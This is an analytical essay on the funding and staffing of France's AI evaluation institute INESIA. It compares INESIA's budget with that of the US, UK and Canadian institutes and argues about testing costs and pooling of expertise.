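Senators were already worried about the SGDSN's funding before INESIA existed. In a report on the 2025 budget, the Sénat described falling appropriations and stagnant staffing at the secretariat. A year later, in another report for the Sénat, Cadic and Vallet called the 2025 allocation insufficient but found the increase planned for 2026 consistent with the government's national strategic review.

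In response, the head of ANSSI explained that the money the government added during 2025 had also paid for infrastructure programmes that the agency would otherwise have postponed, according to the Sénat's summary of the same report. This largely concedes the criticism, since the original budget did not cover what ANSSI had planned to do. It also suggests that ANSSI might delay its work for INESIA when money runs short.

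Masset and Boero also had broader targets than INESIA when they criticised AI funding.

When INESIA published its first work in December 2026, France emphasised the institute's expertise, according to the AFP article on Boursorama. INESIA may well have that expertise, but even a very good team can be too small to test every important model.

### What foreign institutes spend

People who call INESIA small are usually comparing it with the British and American institutes. The amounts below come from IFP, a US think tank, and Wikipedia's article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, so they are less reliable than official accounts. INESIA's cells are empty because the French budget documents contain no figure for it.

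| Institute | Amount | Period | Average per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INESIA | | | | |
| CAISI, United States | $15 million | Fiscal year 2026 | $15 million | IFP |
| Canada's AI safety institute | C$50 million | Five years | C$10 million | Wikipedia |
| Forerunner of the UK AISI | £100 million | Initial budget, 2023 | | Wikipedia |

The American institute, CAISI, had roughly twice as much money per year as Canada's. Canada's headline amount is more than twice as large, even after currency conversion, because it covers five years. Its C$50 million comes to C$10 million a year, a little over €6 million at 2025 exchange rates, while CAISI had $15 million a year, or about €13 million.

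The British figure is even easier to misuse. The £100 million was the starting budget of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the UK AISI in November 2023. Spread over a hypothetical four years, it would come to £25 million a year, a bit more than twice CAISI's budget. Treating the whole amount as an annual budget would make the gap look about four times larger.

IFP's single-year figure for CAISI's budget is $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan that covers two years. Counting the whole loan in 2026 would bring the figure to $20 million.

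Research grants are another problem, because money for outside researchers does not pay for an institute's own testers. Canada's institute has a research programme of about C$27 million, according to the Paris Peace Forum. If that is part of the C$50 million, C$23 million is left for everything else, or C$4.6 million a year. The UK AISI also has a large grant portfolio.

Comparisons of budgets and staff also leave out work that other bodies do for free. CAISI works with other US agencies, and an executive order of June 2026 gave the National Security Agency its own classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's costs are presumably not in CAISI's $15 million. This omission matters even more for INESIA. If its members lent it 30 engineers who cost €85,000 a year each, the institute would be using about €2.6 million of work a year and could truthfully report a budget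 of zero.

So these figures cannot prove that INESIA is smaller than its peers, although the critics may well be right. They do suggest what a modest institute costs. The 50 employees that Institut Montaigne wanted would cost €4.25 million a year in pay and, with some computing added, would make an institute roughly the size of Canada's.

Matching a foreign budget would not necessarily make INESIA big enough. IFP looked at the tasks the US government had given CAISI and concluded that CAISI's $15 million was inadequate and that it needed at least $26 million a year. This seems a better method than comparing countries, and the February 2026 roadmap would be a good place to start a similar assessment of INESIA.

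### The risk of testing too cheaply

The best argument for a larger INESIA is that an underfunded evaluator will underestimate what a model can do. CeSIA and the Paris Peace Forum point out that a model's measured abilities keep rising as the tester spends more on computing. An evaluator with little computing power may therefore mistake the limits of its own budget for the limits of the model.

The error can be large. If a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a test network on each independent attempt, an evaluator who can run only one attempt will probably see it fail. The chance of at least one success rises to 65% with ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and 99.5% with fifty. Criminals can keep trying until something works, so the figure for fifty attempts is the more relevant one for a hospital.

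Statistics can fix part of this. If an evaluator sees three successes in thirty attempts, it can estimate the success rate and calculate what would happen with many more attempts. But this doesn't help when the model needs days for a single attempt, because a tester who stops it after an hour learns very little about what it would have done later.

Tests also go out of date quickly. The Paris Peace Forum cites work by the UK AISI on the length of the hacking tasks that leading models can complete without help. That length was doubling every 4.7 months in early 2026, compared with an estimate of every eight months a few months earlier. At the faster rate, the tasks become almost six times longer in a year. The cost of running them will probably rise less than that, since computing gets cheaper, but an institute with a fixed budget could still fall behind.

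The need for computing power is especially clear with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which it presented as the largest such model ever, and CeSIA noted that Moonshot had published no safety evaluation. INESIA could test a model like this without the developer's permission, but it would need enough machines to run it and people who know how to attack it.

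INESIA may be able to borrow the machines through Inria, which is a partner in AI Factory France. Selma Souihel of Inria described this project at the Opecst hearing. It was launched in 2025 to give researchers and companies easier access to computing, data and models. However, the white paper warns that little of the public computing available to researchers is set up for this kind of testing. A secret evaluation of a model's hacking abilities may also be hard to run on machines that many outsiders share.

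### The case for pooling

Campus France reported at the launch that the government presented INESIA as a way to bring together experts France already had. With teams like LNE's in place, building another from nothing would have been wasteful.

Pooling also suits this job. The Paris Peace Forum found that people who combine machine learning with practical security skills are rare, and that AI companies attract them with higher pay and better computing resources. A team of ANSSI's security engineers and Inria's researchers can cover both subjects without needing many people who know both. Germany seems to have reached a similar conclusion. In June 2026, its National Security Council approved an AI security institute built on two existing agencies, one for information security and one for telecommunications and other networks.

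France could also save money by sharing work with other countries. If the British have already built a good test, INESIA has little reason to pay for another. The European Commission announced in July 2026 that it would develop an EU capacity for evaluating AI models, including their cybersecurity. This capacity could take over some of the most expensive work.

Sharing a test saves the cost of designing it, but each institute that wants to check the result must still run it. The white paper found that the existing shared tests rely mostly on simplified exercises that models soon master, and that there is no agreed standard for adequate evidence. One respondent, from an international organisation in France, complained that tests and datasets focus on English and on richer countries, and so underestimate risks elsewhere. France could rely on foreign tests for many things, but it would still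 need enough people to notice when a test does not fit French conditions.

INESIA's official status may help it gain access to models more than a few million euros in extra funding would. The white paper reports that access has improved for a small group of national bodies and approved evaluators, while independent researchers still depend on arrangements that developers can withdraw.

A large budget also does not protect an institute from politics. On 9 November 2026, Euronews' *Le centre américain de sécurité de l’IA CAISSI sans direction* (2026) reported that CAISI had no leadership and was moving closer to the White House. This only modestly supports the French approach, since CAISI never had an especially large budget. Being part of the government does not set CAISI apart, since INESIA is too, and the UK's AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the science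 department.

INESIA would probably cope better than CAISI with losing its leaders, because its members would still employ its engineers and most of them would still have evaluation or security work. But this would also make INESIA easy to abandon, since each member could quietly move its people to other projects.
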